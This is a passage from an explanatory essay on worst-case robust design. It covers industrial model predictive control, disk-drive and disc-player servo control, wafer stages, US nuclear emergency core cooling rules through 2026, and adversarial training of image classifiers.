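Forbes and colleagues therefore argue that many industries need easier upkeep more than better algorithms. Saudi Aramco, where two of them worked, had more than 100 MPC systems at 20 sites and a small central group of experts to oversee them. Forbes and colleagues also cite a survey of Japanese users in which 33 per cent called dealing with declining performance a major problem. Their advice often involves giving up some performance. Many engineers choose a simple model with only a gain, a delay and a response time, even if a more complex one would fit better, because a non-expert can check whether the three numbers are plausible. They may also split one large controller into several small ones so that a fault in one does not disable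 the rest. Plants therefore do accept worse nominal performance, but for simplicity rather than a worst-case guarantee.

Mayne himself proposed moving the difficult work offline. Before the plant runs, a computer searches for how much to tighten the limits used in planning so that the plant stays within its true limits under every disturbance, or under a large sample of disturbances if occasional violations are acceptable. This search can be slow because it doesn't have to keep up with the running plant. During operation, one ordinary MPC calculation uses the tightened limits to plan a central path, and another steers the plant back to that path after a disturbance. Mayne offered the scheme only to show that simpler methods were possible. It would still require upkeep, because someone would have to repeat the search whenever the plant changed enough to need a new model.

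He also wanted researchers to compare their methods with ordinary MPC. He quoted W. M. Wonham's 1969 warning about designing feedback for random disturbances. Wonham expected only marginal gains unless the disturbances were very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway".

### The case for robust MPC

The $350,000 in the furnace example overstates the cost of robustness, because no refinery runs with a margin of zero and operators already set margins by hand. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025), which studies a controller with 47 variables at the Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia, describes how operators loosen or tighten its limits as conditions change, which can affect profits. After one bad afternoon, an operator might keep the furnace 3 degrees below its limit from then on. A calculated margin of 2 degrees would be safer than guesswork and more profitable.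 *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, a 2025 review, describes a similar problem in factories, where conservative rule-based margins can limit performance.

Robust methods might also save labour, the benefit that persuaded European space companies to use H-infinity control. Qin and Badgwell expected that stability guarantees would considerably shorten the tuning and testing of MPC, and predicted that robust methods would eventually reach commercial products. But they noted that most published methods could not handle something as simple as a change of target.

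Researchers have since dealt with that problem. Camacho and his colleagues developed a tube controller that can follow a changing target and tried it on an experimental solar plant in Almería, Spain, where it controlled the temperature of hot oil. They set the size of the uncertainty by comparing their model with many measurements. Even so, Camacho told a conference on robust control in 2015 that robust MPC designs "are not used in industry". The difficulties he listed were modelling the uncertainty, calculating the sets and solving the optimisation. He also pointed out that ordinary MPC, if it is designed to be stable, already has some robustness under mild conditions, in that small disturbances cause only small deviations. Engineers can't use that result to work out how large a disturbance a particular furnace can take, but it helps explain why plants manage without the worst-case version.

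Work from 2025 and 2026 has still mostly been tested in simulation. *Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control of anaerobic co-digestion* (2026) applies the method to tanks in which bacteria turn farm waste into gas. The tube controller handled noise and model errors better than ordinary MPC, but the version with a tube calculated in advance may be too conservative. The controller also relied on quantities that operators cannot measure while a real plant is running. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) is closer to Mayne's proposal. Its controller uses tightened limits that the designers check beforehand on random cases, and it ran on industrial hardware connected to a simulated reactor.

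Drug makers use crystallisation to purify their products. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) calls robust and stochastic MPC "the natural next step" for this process. But even ordinary MPC is not yet common there, and PID control still dominates. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) lists the balance between conservatism and performance as an unsolved problem, particularly for tube methods.

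### What catches a failure

Plants can use an MPC controller with no worst-case guarantee because they do not rely on it for safety. If a critical measurement fails, some of the MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed shut off immediately. The PID controllers underneath keep running, and the operators take over. An alarm warns them if a temperature or pressure goes too far past its normal limit.

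If they do not respond in time, a separate shutdown system acts. It has its own sensors, valves, and computer or relays, so a fault in the main control system should not disable it. It does no planning and cuts off the fuel when the furnace passes a fixed temperature. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades them by how often they may fail when needed. A system in the second of its four grades must work at least 99 times out of 100.

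Pressure vessels also have relief valves, which open mechanically. Engineers size them for the worst event they consider credible, such as a fire around the vessel or a blocked outlet. So refineries do use worst-case design, but in simple devices that serve one purpose and barely reduce daily production.

A robust MPC controller could not replace these devices, because its guarantee covers only the disturbances in its set. Suppose a thermometer drifts until it reads 5 degrees low. Qin and Badgwell found that MPC products generally did not detect such errors if the reading still looked normal. A robust controller would generally miss them too, and could hold the furnace several degrees above its limit while its calculations appeared correct. Adding the sensor error to the set would require another 5 degrees of margin.

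Extra protection usually costs less when it comes from outside the controller. Suppose the furnace reaches its shutdown temperature once in ten years and the shutdown system fails once in 100 attempts. The furnace will then overheat dangerously about once in 1,000 years. A better controller that halved how often the furnace reached its shutdown temperature would make that once in 2,000 years. A second, independent shutdown device, as reliable as the first, would make it once in 100,000 years without lowering the furnace's normal temperature.

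This arithmetic works only if the devices fail independently and someone maintains them. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, and the explosion injured 43 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the operators saw a steady level while petrol kept flowing in. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position.

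## Disk drives, disc players and chip-making machines

A refinery controller runs one plant, but a maker of disk drives or disc players may put the same controller into millions of units. No two motors or metal arms are identical, and the controller has to work with all of them. Engineers can measure this variation and use it as the uncertainty set, so worst-case design seems ideal here. But they can also measure each unit and tune its controller to fit, which may remove much of the need for robustness.

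### Turning measured drives into a set

A hard disk drive stores data in circular tracks less than 100 nanometres wide. A voice coil motor, which works like a loudspeaker, swings the arm that carries the magnetic head, and a micro-actuator near the tip makes smaller, faster corrections. The controller uses position marks on the disk to keep the head over its track. It must correct for air currents inside the drive, tracks that are not quite round, and music from a laptop's speakers.

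To measure a drive, engineers feed an oscillating signal into each actuator and record how far and how late the head moves, one frequency at a time. The test takes less than a minute. Honda and Seiler, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Hard Disk Drives*, used the results from 27 drives in a project that Seagate funded. At each frequency, a drive's strength and lag make one point on a plane, so 27 drives give 27 points. For a single actuator, Honda and Seiler's method amounts to finding the smallest circle that contains them all:

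minimise r over G₀, subject to |Gₖ − G₀| ≤ r for every drive k

Gₖ is the measured response of drive k. The centre of the circle, G₀, is the nominal model at that frequency, and the radius r is the permitted error.

The smallest circle that covers every unit is usually not centred on their average. In a simulated example with 100 units, a circle centred on the average needed a radius of 6.5 to cover them all, while the smallest circle had a radius of 4.3. Many of the units lay close together and pulled the average towards them, away from the outliers. Using the smallest circle's centre makes the design less conservative and still covers every measured unit.

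At high frequencies the drives differed so much that r exceeded the size of G₀. The circle then includes zero and points on the far side of it, so the set contains drives that move the opposite way from the nominal one. No controller can rely on feedback at those frequencies. The variation between drives therefore limited the speed of any robust controller, whatever its design.

### What the worst unit costs

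Yield is the share of units that pass the factory's tests. Suppose the motors' strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the loop is the earlier example's integrator with a delay. The strongest motor has the smallest stability margin. If only one unit in a million is allowed to fall short of the 60-degree margin, the controller has to suit a motor 48 per cent stronger than average, and the average unit runs at 68 per cent of the speed it could safely reach.

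The maker could scrap the strongest 1 per cent of units instead. The controller would then have to suit a motor only 23 per cent stronger than average, and the average unit would run at 81 per cent of its safe speed. Scrapping 1 per cent of ten million $50 units would cost $5 million. Unlike an aircraft designer, who cannot discard the windiest 1 per cent of days, a manufacturer can discard its worst products, so the size of the set it must design for is partly a business decision.

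Warranty costs come from units that pass the test and fail later, for example because parts wear or warm up. Manufacturers sold 564 million drives in 2014 (Honda, 2016, *Temperature Dependent Robust Control of Hard Disk Drives Using Parameter Varying Techniques*). If one in 10,000 had become unstable in use, 56,400 drives would have been faulty.

A sample of 27 drives is too small to rule out such rare failures. For any single quantity, such as the frequency at which the arm vibrates, the chance that the next drive falls outside the range of the first 27 is 2 in 28, or about 7 per cent. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 would take about 20,000 drives. Testing them at a minute each would take about two weeks on one test bench, which is feasible for a drive maker. But the sample would also have to include drives from every supplier and production batch.

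### The Minnesota controllers

Honda and Seiler, at the University of Minnesota, used μ-synthesis to design one controller for the whole set. They cut it from 76 states to 20 because a drive has limited computing power. They checked the smaller controller against the measured responses and then ran it successfully on one drive from the same product line. They did not compare it with Seagate's own controller, so the test does not show whether Seagate would have gained anything by switching.

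For his later thesis, Honda had data from 16 drives at six temperatures between 16 and 60 degrees Celsius. He designed two robust controllers to cover all of them. The one designed to suppress low-frequency disturbances much more strongly was unstable on a real drive, although it had looked stable in the calculations. Honda's explanation is that it did not suppress those disturbances well enough. The low-frequency measurements were also the noisiest, and Honda had set the error bounds there by his own judgement. If he set them too low, the real drive may have been outside the range of behaviour the controller was designed to cover.

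The other controller worked, but at its worst frequency it amplified disturbances by 10 decibels, or about threefold. Seiler gives a factor of 2 as the typical limit for a robust loop.

Temperature matters because heat softens the metal of the arm, so it vibrates at lower frequencies. Modern drives contain a temperature sensor, so Honda designed one controller for the coldest condition and one for the hottest, and interpolated between them. In simulations based on the measured drives, this raised the bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the loop usefully suppresses disturbances, by about 10 per cent over a single controller for all temperatures. The drive's firmware could not yet change controllers as the temperature changed, so Honda tested only the 30-degree version on a real drive. The bandwidth rose by less than in the simulations, but disturbances in one band of frequencies were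 20 to 30 per cent smaller.

Even with these robust controllers, engineers had to calibrate the strength of the micro-actuator on each drive, and Honda thinks this is one reason the real drive did not match the simulation. Drive makers can also measure how far each track departs from a circle and store the correction on the disk.

### Compact disc players

Philips was studying robust control for its disc players by 1990. *Multivariable application of μ-analysis to servo system design* (Steinbuch, Terlouw and colleagues, 1990) said that designers of such products emphasised robustness because of product variations and tolerances. According to *Robust control of a compact disc player* (Steinbuch, 1991), the laser could stray at most 0.05 micrometres from its track and 0.5 micrometres from perfect focus. If the hole in a disc is 70 micrometres off centre, the track swings 70 micrometres each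 way on every turn, and the controller has to reduce the tracking error by a factor of 1,400.

Steinbuch began with a model of more than 100 states, based on a detailed simulation of the mechanism, and simplified it. In a second paper, *Robust control of a compact disc player* (1992), Steinbuch, Schootstra and Bosgra then used μ-synthesis to design a tracking controller for a set of plants with structured errors. They succeeded "at the cost of many design iterations", and ran it in an experimental set-up. In *Multivariable control of a compact disc player using DSPs* (1994), Steinbuch, Van Groos and colleagues designed a controller for tracking and focusing together. They had to reduce its size before running it on digital signal processors, chips built for fast arithmetic. By 1998 the research also covered hard disks and knocks from outside, which *Industrial perspective on robust control*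 (1998) includes among the disturbances.

The compact disc players then on sale handled variation differently, by measuring the strength of the tracking loop and adjusting themselves to it. *Adaptive control of the radial servo system of a compact disc player* explains that this strength varied widely, partly because of tolerances in the player's parts and partly because discs differ optically. Tuning at the factory would not have been enough, because the strength could change whenever the customer put in a different disc.

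To take the measurement, the player adds a small oscillation to the loop. In the simplest version, it uses the frequency at which a signal should go around the loop and return the same size. If the signal returns 1.3 times as large, the loop's gain is too high, and the player divides it by 1.3. The paper proposes a self-tuning controller that would not need the added signal.

A player that measures its loop with an added signal is much less likely to drift into instability than the adaptive controllers in Rohrs's examples, because it adjusts only one number and can measure that number directly at a frequency that matters for stability.

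### Wafer stages

Chip makers print circuits with wafer scanners, which project a pattern through a lens onto a silicon wafer. One stage moves the wafer under the lens while another moves the patterned mask, called a reticle, in step with it. Faster stages let a scanner print more chips per hour. The Dutch company ASML, the largest maker, sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, and the most advanced cost well over $100 million each. At that price, a day spent measuring and tuning each machine adds little to the cost.

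Robust control can still help with a single machine, where the uncertainty set covers what engineers do not know about that machine instead of the differences between units. De Callafon and Van den Hof (2001), in *Multivariable Feedback Relevant System Identification of a Wafer Stepper System*, estimated such a set from experiments on the positioning mechanism of a stepper, a machine that exposes the wafer one area at a time. In *Control-relevant Identification and Robust Motion Control of a Wafer Stage* (2002), they turned this into a cycle of measuring the machine, bounding the model's errors, and designing a controller for the worst case.

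The bounds let engineers check a new controller before they install it. They calculate its worst performance over the set and compare that with the existing controller's performance. If the new controller's worst case is better, the switch must be an improvement, provided the real machine is in the set. De Callafon and Van den Hof used the method successfully on a wafer stage in a test set-up. *Experimentally validated multivariable μ feedback controller design for a high-precision wafer stage* (Van de Wal, van Baars and colleagues, 2001) also took μ-synthesis as far as experiments.

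Heertjes and van der Veek (2015) came closer to production, with measurements from an industrial wafer scanner. Scanners already had a controller that made the reticle stage respond to the wafer stage. As wafer stages became faster, it became more useful for the wafer stage to respond to the reticle stage as well. But the two stages then form one loop, and tuning each separately no longer ensures that the whole system is stable. They used H-infinity control to design the link between the stages with a guarantee of stability. Robust control solved a problem caused by the interaction between the stages, which more accurate measurements of each stage would not have removed.

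Lighter stages could create more demand for such methods. A light stage can accelerate faster but also bends more, and *Connecting system identification and robust control for next-generation motion control* warns that the usual design procedures do not produce good enough models of the bending. Metal structures have sharp resonances, so a small error in a resonance's frequency causes a large error in the modelled response. If a resonance has damping of 0.5 per cent and its true frequency is 1 per cent higher than the model's, the model's response at the true peak is wrong by almost 200 per cent. A circle wide enough to cover that error also includes the response of a stage that moves the wrong way.

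*Iterative Identification and Control Using Non-normalized Coprime Factors* (Boeren, Lanzon and Oomen, 2020) describes the same problem with a standard measure of the distance between models. Small errors in such resonances make the distance large and the guarantees conservative. To address this, the paper represents the model and its errors differently, and it applies the method to a wafer stage. Research on measurement continues, and *Frequency domain identification for multivariable motion control systems* (van der Hulst, 2025) tests identification methods on a prototype stage.

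### When tuning each unit is better

In the bell-curve example, the average unit ran at 68 per cent of its safe speed when every unit had the same controller. If the factory measures each motor's strength to within 5 per cent and adjusts the gain to match, the average unit reaches about 95 per cent, and the maker does not have to scrap the strong motors. Tuning each unit works better here because the measurement error is much smaller than the differences between units.

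The test also has to be cheap. A one-minute test on each of the 564 million drives sold in 2014 would have kept more than 1,000 test stations busy all year. Drives and disc players already contain the motor, sensor and processor that the test needs, so they can do some of the measuring themselves and avoid much of this expense.

Tuning works less well for anything that changes faster than the product can measure it, such as a knock to a portable player. It can also backfire. If a scratch on the disc spoils the measurement and the player doubles its gain, the loop may perform worse than with no tuning. A maker can limit how far the gain may move, but then has to make sure the loop is stable over that whole range, which is still a worst-case problem, though smaller than the original one.

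Engineers can therefore use both methods, tuning the controller for the differences they can measure and keeping a margin for the rest. Zhu, Serrano and Weiland automated this in *Towards a Multivariable Auto-Tuner*. Their software measures a machine, estimates how wrong the resulting model could be, and designs a robust controller for that machine. They intended it for people with no training in control engineering and tested it on a simulated wafer stage.

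Engineers who work on precision machines now mostly use simpler tools. They typically measure the machine's response, shape a PID-type controller by hand for each direction of motion, and add feedforward, which applies the force a planned movement should need without waiting for an error. They leave ordinary stability margins to cover whatever the measurements missed.

There is little evidence that manufacturers have sold products with μ or H-infinity controllers. The Philips controllers ran in experimental set-ups, the Minnesota ones on test drives, and the H-infinity link between stages on an industrial scanner. Companies may be keeping some commercial use secret. Honda and Seiler, for example, had to disguise the frequencies in their graphs for confidentiality. The clearest documented case of a method in mass production is the disc player that measured its own loop and adjusted the gain.

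## Emergency cooling rules for nuclear reactors

Rocket makers, refineries and electronics firms mostly decided for themselves how much worst-case protection to pay for, but in 1974 the US government began requiring nuclear plant operators to show, by worst-case calculation, that they could cool a reactor after a major pipe break. It has loosened the requirement in stages since the 1980s.

### Cooling a reactor with a broken pipe

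Most power reactors heat water by pumping it past thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium fuel. In a loss-of-coolant accident, or LOCA, a pipe breaks and the water escapes, within about half a minute in the largest breaks. Without the water, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. After 100 seconds this decay heat is about 3.3 per cent of full power, or 113 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,400 megawatts of heat.

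The tubes, called cladding, are made of a zirconium alloy that reacts with steam when hot. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and leaves the metal brittle. Cold water can then shatter the tubes, and loose fuel may block the gaps the water has to flow through. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) must therefore get water to the fuel before the cladding has been too hot for too long. Nobody can test this by cutting the main pipe of a working power plant, so regulators have to rely on calculations.

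### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim rules in 1971 that limited the temperature of fuel cladding to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. In small-scale tests in Idaho shortly before, emergency water had escaped through the break instead of reaching the simulated core. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that emergency cooling systems might not work, and the AEC agreed to hold public hearings. By April 1973 the hearings had lasted 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973).

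Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of environmental groups, questioned witnesses on more than 50 of those days. It complained that members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's independent panel of experts, answered written questions but did not testify. In one answer, the committee conceded that some parts of the analysis were not yet proven conservative, though it still thought reactors could run without undue risk.

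The coalition objected most strongly to the AEC's exclusion of the causes and probability of a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) from discussion. AEC staff replied that the rule assumed the accident had already happened, so the only question was whether the cooling system would control it. The AEC was in effect writing an uncertainty set, because it specified an accident the system had to handle regardless of how likely it was.

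Reactor makers argued that the interim rules were already cautious enough. Three of them offered new information near the end, but the staff would not use it because it was outside the record and too incomplete to evaluate. Among the government's own experts, some of the twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Aerojet Nuclear Company at first disputed the staff's technical views, and two staff members largely disagreed with the staff's original position.

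Because of experiments on brittle zirconium, the staff eventually proposed a stricter rule that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and added a limit on oxidation. The AEC adopted both changes and published the final rule in January 1974.

### What Appendix K required

The first of the rule's two parts, Section 50.46 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy, sets the limits. Calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F, oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness, and the hydrogen released must not exceed 1 per cent of what the cladding could produce if all of it reacted. The core must also stay in a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to keep cooling it for as long as necessary.

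Appendix K prescribes how to do the calculation. A staff paper from the NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, counts about 40 required and acceptable features. These are some of the assumptions that the 1974 rules imposed:

| Subject | What analysts had to assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | 102 per cent of the licensed level when the pipe breaks |
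| Decay heat | 120 per cent of a 1971 draft standard, for a reactor that has run indefinitely |
| Break | Every size up to a clean cut through the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure |
| Emergency water that arrives early, in pressurised reactors | All of it escapes through the break |
| Boiling | Once part of a fuel rod overheats while the reactor is emptying, the most effective kind of boiling does not return there during that phase |

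Together, the first two assumptions raise the calculated heat by a factor of 1.02 × 1.2, or 1.224. After 100 seconds, the cooling system in the calculation has to remove about 139 megawatts of heat instead of 113.

Adding up pessimistic assumptions gives a result much less likely than any one of them. Suppose ten independent uncertainties each shift the peak temperature by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50°F. If analysts set each one to a value that it exceeds only one time in 20, they add 822°F to the calculated peak. But the combined effect of all ten exceeds 260°F only one time in 20. The other 562°F comes from treating every uncertainty as if all were at their worst at once, as Soyster's method did with the weights of shipping containers.

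### What the limit cost

A plant's compliance depended on the calculated temperature at the hottest point on its hottest fuel rod. If that temperature was above 2,200°F, the operator had to reduce the power of the hottest rods, and perhaps of the whole reactor.

When the NRC amended the rule, it estimated in the Federal Register (1988) that a plant able to raise its power by 5 per cent would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy over time. Other plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. Westinghouse, which had 47 plants in operation and 10 under construction, told the NRC that loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) calculations limited most of them.

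The rule could also make plants less safe in other ways. Neutrons from the core gradually embrittle the steel vessel around it, which could then crack if cold water suddenly entered. Fuel designers can protect the vessel by shifting power towards the middle of the core, but this makes the hottest rods hotter, so the LOCA limit restricted how much power they could shift. Analysts also had to assume that the plant lost outside electricity as the pipe broke, so emergency diesel generators typically had to start within about ten seconds. Testing such fast starts wears out the engines, which a plant needs in any power cut, a far more common event than a severed pipe.

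### Measuring the real margin

Between 1978 and 1985, engineers in Idaho deliberately caused a series of loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) in a small nuclear reactor called LOFT. In a large-break test in 1979, its hottest cladding reached about 1,190°F. Water surged back through the core within seconds and cooled the rods, an effect that analysts could not count on under Appendix K. In a 1982 test, the engineers cut off the pumps early to prevent this, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F, still some 700 degrees below the limit. LOFT's core was less than half as tall as a commercial one, so these temperatures do not apply directly to a power plant. They were mainly used to check the computer models that predict temperatures in commercial reactors.

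Researchers also re-examined the fear, which had alarmed critics in the early 1970s, that emergency water might escape before it reached the core. According to the Federal Register notice, the first full-scale test, in a programme called 2D/3D, showed more margin than researchers had expected from small-scale tests.

Better measurements of decay heat led to a new standard in 1979, with an uncertainty of only a few per cent for most of the period that matters in a LOCA. The NRC accepted it, but only as grounds for relaxing assumptions that Appendix K did not require (NRC, *Item C-5*). The extra 20 per cent was in the regulation itself, and it remains in the current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, along with the 1971 draft standard.

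### The 1988 amendment

The NRC first loosened the rule in 1983, when it let companies use statistics to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumption in their models that Appendix K did not specifically require, according to an NRC summary. General Electric used this method in a new model that gave most of its plants the relief their operators wanted.

The 1988 amendment went further and let each plant choose between two methods. A plant could keep using Appendix K, or it could use a realistic model, compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. Engineers call the second method best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. The NRC accepted a 95% probability as high enough and left the 2,200°F limit unchanged.

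The industry strongly supported the change. One opponent wrote that the amendment was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that these conservatisms had served the public well in 1974, when nobody knew much about how the cooling would perform, but that keeping them now would use up resources better spent on safety elsewhere.

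Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether the NRC should forbid power increases until it had resolved its open questions about severe accidents. The NRC decided against this. Its staff had calculated that raising power by 5 per cent would increase the radioactive material in the core by less than 5 per cent, a negligible amount compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape in a meltdown.

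The NRC's most far-reaching argument was that a large break is so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. If so, the 1974 rule had restricted plants for years while adding little safety. But the argument depends on the probability of a break, a subject the AEC had kept out of the hearings.

### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as decay heat, the size of the break and how fast steam carries heat away. Analysts draw a value for each input from its estimated distribution, run the model, and record the peak cladding temperature. They do this 59 times and report the highest result.

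By definition, a single run has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile. The chance that all 59 do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The chance that at least one reaches it is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.952

so analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the highest of the 59 temperatures is at or above the level that 95 per cent of cases stay below. With 58 runs the figure is just under 95 per cent. The method comes from work that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941, and reactor companies took it up in the early 2000s. As with the scenario approach in control design, the number of uncertain inputs makes no difference.

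The formula covers only one quantity, so Westinghouse uses 124 runs to cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together. Analysts also have to accept the first set of runs they make, because if a company ran two sets of 59 and submitted the one with the lower maximum, its confidence would fall from 95.2 to 90.5 per cent.

The remaining 5 per cent of cases applies only if the accident happens. If a large break occurred once in 100,000 years of operation, the cladding would exceed the limit no more than about once in two million years. Cladding at the limit would still have to get more than 1,000 degrees hotter to melt.

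### Turning margin into electricity

Suppose the old method gives a peak of 2,150°F for a plant and the realistic one gives 1,750°F. The plant is as safe as before, but its calculated margin is 400 degrees larger. Operators could use this margin to run some fuel rods hotter and get more energy from each load of fuel, to give diesel generators more time to start, or to raise the reactor's power.

Appendix K added 2 per cent to reactor power to allow for errors in measuring it. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) amended the rule to let plants with more accurate instruments use a smaller allowance. Under the original rule, the operator of a reactor licensed for 3,400 megawatts of heat had to show that the reactor could survive a loss-of-coolant accident from 3,468 megawatts. If new meters measure power to within 0.6 per cent, the reactor can run at 3,447 megawatts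 and still be covered by the same analysis. Better measurement thus gives the operator another 47 megawatts of heat, enough for about 16 megawatts of electricity, without changes to the emergency equipment.

The extra power does not reduce safety only if the meters are as accurate as they seem. In 2003 the operator of the Byron plant in Illinois found that noise had corrupted the signals of its ultrasonic flow meters, so its reactors had been running above their licensed power. Byron was using the meters to correct older instruments, but a plant that had used such meters to justify raising its power would have had less margin to absorb the error.

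In 1988 the NRC expected power increases of no more than about 5 per cent, because turbines and other hardware would set the next limit. Some owners later replaced that hardware. The Ginna plant in New York State raised its power by 16.8 per cent in 2006, supported by a best-estimate analysis of large breaks. The NRC has approved more than 160 power increases since the 1970s, which together added about as much capacity as eight large reactors. LOCA margin was only one of the things that made these increases possible, and some plants had always had enough of it.

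### Errors that the old margin covered

The best argument for keeping unused margin is that it also protects against mistakes nobody has found. The 1988 amendment contains an example. Appendix K had approved a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow for the heat that steam and water remove from a hot rod, but later research showed that it sometimes overestimated this heat, an unsafe error. The NRC let existing models keep the formula because their other assumptions more than made up for the error. But if a company changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, it could no longer use the formula where it was unsafe. Otherwise, a plant might have raised its power using margin that was already covering a known error.

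The NRC could make such a rule only for an error it knew about. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* reports that research had since identified new ways cladding becomes brittle during a loss-of-coolant accident. The limits themselves, which the 1988 amendment had left unchanged, could therefore be too lenient for some fuel. In 2011 the NRC also warned that some realistic models ignored how uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, which makes older fuel hotter when the accident begins. Running such a model 59 times does not correct the error, because every run contains it.

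Plants have to look for errors in their models and report them. Since 1988 they have had 30 days to report any that change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F in either direction. The sizes of the errors are added regardless of sign, so a plant that finds one of +30°F and another of −30°F has to report 60°F. The NRC insisted on this because two large errors that cancel still cast doubt on the model.

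### The rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations (NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the resulting rules). The proposal that affects emergency cooling came out in July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

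NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plants choose new cooling rules that divide pipe breaks by size. The existing design requirements would still apply to breaks up to a "transition" size. Larger breaks, which are much less likely, would count as beyond what the plant is designed for. Plants would still have to show that they could cope with these breaks, up to a complete cut through the largest pipe, but their analysts could assume that outside electricity stayed on and that no emergency equipment failed. They could also count on equipment that does not meet the standards for safety systems.

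Analysts could also use expected values for these larger breaks, with no allowance for uncertainty, which control engineers would call nominal design. If a plant used all the resulting margin, so that its best estimate was just below the limit, it would have a roughly even chance of exceeding the limit if such a break occurred. The NRC justifies this approach on the grounds that such a break is very unlikely. The agency lists power increases and leaving fuel in the reactor for longer among the possible uses of the new margin.

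The NRC (2006) drafted a similar rule two decades ago but dropped it in 2016. In 2025 it also turned down a petition from Ralph Meyer to remove the temperature and oxidation limits, according to its denial notice.

The proposal is one of 27 rulemakings under the order. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the ACRS, the expert panel that had reviewed the 1988 amendment. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the panel will concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues.

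eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* shows that both the realistic method and Appendix K were still in force in July 2026. The NRC had planned to publish the final version of the new rule on 23 November, according to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). It had not done so by late October, when Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

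## Image classifiers trained against worst-case inputs

No regulator required worst-case design in machine learning. Researchers took it up in the 2010s after finding a weakness in image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can often make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. The main defence is adversarial training, in which a computer searches for the most damaging small change to each training picture and the classifier learns from the altered versions. It works much better than it did in 2017, but there is little sign that companies use it.

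### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is large when the classifier's answer for picture x is far from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the problem to

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

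Here δ is a change to the picture and S is the set of changes an opponent may make. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part finds the parameters that keep the average damage low. In their main tests, S contained every change that moves no colour value by more than a fixed amount ε:

S = {δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i}

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, each photograph with 3,072 colour values. The opponent can change all of these values at once, each by up to ε, which is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the scale.

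This is the kind of uncertainty set that robust control uses. Zames surrounded a nominal plant with a ball of possible plants, and Mądry and colleagues surround each picture with a box of possible pictures, both without assigning probabilities. Mądry and colleagues credit robust optimisation and the statistician Abraham Wald, not control theory. Parrilo lists robust control, robust optimisation and robust machine learning in order of date, then quotes Karl Marx's remark that history repeats itself "first as tragedy, second as farce".

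The formula takes the worst case over changes but the average over pictures, so a classifier can score well and still fail on many individual pictures. The inner problem, finding the worst change to each picture, is also too hard to solve exactly. Control engineers who cannot compute μ use an upper bound, which can overstate the danger but not understate it. A search for damaging changes can understate the danger, because it may miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept finding about the same loss, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search found the worst change.

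Other defences have looked safe only because the attacks used to test them were weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard set of four attacks and records any lower accuracy that researchers later find with stronger ones. One defence published in 2020 was 18.5 per cent accurate in the standard test but only 7.4 per cent accurate in a stronger one. Three other published defences were less than 1 per cent accurate.

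### What it cost in 2017

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training, and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still classified 45.8 per cent of pictures correctly under their hardest attack, a measure called robust accuracy.

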